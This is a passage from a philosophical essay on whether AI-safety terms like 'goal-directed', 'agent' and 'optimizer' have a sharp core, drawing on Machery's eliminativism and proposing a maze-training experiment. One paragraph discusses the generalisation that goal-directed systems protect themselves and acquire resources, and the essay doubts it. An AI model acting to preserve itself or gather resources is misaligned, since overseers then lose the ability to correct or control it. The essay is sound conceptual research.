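3. If the idea settles neither the choices nor the conflicts, no exact definition is uniquely correct.

Someone who thinks goal-directedness has a sharp core can answer that a result may depend on stated choices and still be definite, as velocity is definite relative to a reference frame. This answer works once someone has made the choices, but it doesn't help if two researchers choose differently and neither has a reason the other must accept.

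The theorem about optimization measures is one example of conflicting requirements. The trained program that steers a robot to its charger and its randomly generated twin give another, which needs no mathematics. Three claims about them seem plausible:

- Identical programs in identical robots are equally goal-directed.
- The trained program is goal-directed.
- A program that finds the charger by sheer luck is not.

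These claims can't all be true. MEG and the Bayesian test conflict with the claim about luck. Kenton and colleagues' test, when applied to the program alone, conflicts with the claim about the trained program. An account modelled on etiological functions would conflict with the claim that identical programs must get the same verdict.

Even so, conflicting requirements don't prove that a concept has no core, because computability had them too. One might want a mechanical way to list rules for every computable function, with a guarantee that each rule always gives an answer. No such list can exist, because one could then define a new function that applies rule number n to the number n and adds 1. This function would be computable and always give an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list. Mathematicians gave up the guarantee, accepting that some programs never stop, and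 still ended up with one concept. They had a good reason for choosing which requirement to drop, which researchers on goal-directedness don't yet have.

Even if goal-directedness has no sharp core, it can have clear cases. "Tall" has no exact boundary, but a two-metre man is tall by any reasonable standard. If goal-directedness is like this, the mouse that follows the cheese can be clearly goal-directed even if no fact settles whether the thermostat is.

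### Whether to drop the term

The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in his book *Doing without Concepts* (2009) that psychologists should stop using the word "concept". They use it for the knowledge that people retrieve by default when they think about something, such as dogs. Machery thinks people usually have several separate bodies of such knowledge: a prototype, which records what dogs are typically like; a set of exemplars, which are memories of particular dogs; and a theory, which explains why dogs are as they are. In his view, these have little in common, and people often use them in different mental processes.

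As Machery, in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, explains, he doesn't argue that concepts fail to exist because nothing fits their definition. That would require settling how such words refer. His argument is practical:

1. The main job of a theoretical term, in many sciences, is to pick out a natural kind, a class about which scientists can make many generalisations that have a causal basis.
2. If a term fails to do this, there is a presumption in favour of dropping it.
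3. Scientists should then weigh the costs and benefits, and drop the term unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the costs.

Keeping a familiar term may make communication easier, for example, but it may also hold up a better classification.

This argument shares its main premise with the case for several concepts but draws a different conclusion from it. Daniel Weiskopf replies in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts* that the evidence supports pluralism, not elimination. Guido Löhr objects in *Are concepts a natural kind?* that Machery reaches his conclusion only by defining concepts as stable and independent of context. A critic of the definitions of goal-directedness could face the same objection, because whether a class looks mixed or uniform can depend on how it is defined.

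Machery's test requires a generalisation that might hold for all goal-directed systems. The best known in AI safety is that systems with very different goals will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. But a guided missile destroys itself, and a thermostat acquires nothing. The generalisation is more plausible for systems that plan far ahead, and "long-range planner" would be a better name for them than "goal-directed system". Okasha similarly doubts that goal-directed processes in biology have anything important in common.

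However, dropping a term can have serious drawbacks. Bent thinks "agent" has lost its usefulness but wants to redefine it, partly because the word has spread into public policy. Chalmers's test also doesn't imply that every verbal dispute is pointless. If a law regulates "agents", people have to decide what the word covers even when they agree on the facts about every machine.

Rajcic and Søgaard come close to doing without the term in practice. They would put AI systems in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without first deciding what goals the systems have. They cite a study of mice by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity that tracks progress through a task rather than a specific goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 proposal, instead seeks interventions that would separate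 systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises them. The mouse study is a difficult case for this proposal because information about progress might guide behaviour as reliably as a stored goal would.

### What each reading predicts

The number of definitions doesn't favour any of the three readings, because rival definitions are equally likely on each. Computability had several definitions that turned out to be equivalent, many philosophers accept two concepts of function, and complexity has dozens of measures and no agreed definition. Other evidence could distinguish between the readings.

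| Evidence | One unfinished concept | Several concepts | No sharp core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed cases | Revised definitions come to agree | Verdicts stay different, and each suits a different use | Verdicts keep changing with variables, priors and baselines |
| Scores for many systems | One score predicts most of what the others predict | Each score predicts something different | Scores predict little once someone redescribes the systems |
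| One person's conflicting judgements | One gives way on reflection | Both survive reflection | They shift with the wording |
| Generalisations | Hold for all goal-directed systems | Hold within each kind | Hold only for classes that none of the definitions picks out |

An experiment could train several hundred programs to reach a target in a maze, then freeze half of them and let the rest keep learning. Experimenters would calculate each program's MEG and apply the causal test, which checks whether the program adapts when its actions have new effects. They would then move the target in some mazes and swap the controls in others. If MEG best predicted which programs keep heading for the old target, and the causal test best predicted which recover from the swapped controls, the result would favour several concepts. If one score predicted both, it would favour a single concept. If the answer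 changed when the experimenters described the same moves with eight directions instead of four, it would favour the view that no concept here has a sharp core.

The programs would have to include some that adapt badly but score well, and some that do the opposite. Otherwise the scores might rise together only because ordinary training improves both, just as height and weight are different quantities that rise together in children.

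The prediction about judgements adapts a method of Machery's. He and Selja Seppälä asked people whether tomatoes are, in a sense, a fruit, and whether in a sense they are not. Across several such pairs of sentences, between 20 and 80 per cent of people accepted both. Machery treats two bodies of knowledge as separate concepts if they produce conflicting judgements and the person gives neither up. Someone might hesitate to call a woman a grandmother because she has no grey hair, but will change their mind on learning that her daughter has a child, so there is only one concept of a grandmother. Researchers could ask in the same way whether a thermostat has a goal. The answers would show how people ordinarily think about goals, though a science can adopt a concept that ordinary people lack.

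### Different answers for different terms

Each of the three readings could be true of a different word. "Optimizer" looks most like a word for several related concepts. Once people agree on a ranking, a baseline and what counts as a single choice, they can calculate how unlikely a result was and how much expected utility it gained, and theorems connect some of these quantities. People also use "optimizer" for a system that runs an internal search, which is another concept.

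"Agent" may also cover several concepts, since the dispute over AlphaGo's network seems to be about what the word means. But some people are still trying to give it one meaning, and if they found that the capacity to adapt explained most of what matters about agents, that would support treating it as one concept. "Goal-directed" is the term most likely to have no sharp core. A crowd pressing toward a jammed exit, a growing tree and a thermostat each have some features of a clear case, and the ordinary idea doesn't specify how much each feature counts.

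The answers aren't fully independent, because some definitions use one term to explain another. Bent makes goal-directed behaviour a requirement for being an agent, so any vagueness in "goal-directed" carries over to "agent". Kenton and colleagues avoid this by defining agents through adaptation and identifying their goals afterwards. On their approach, "agent" could have a sharp definition even if "goal-directed" never gets one.
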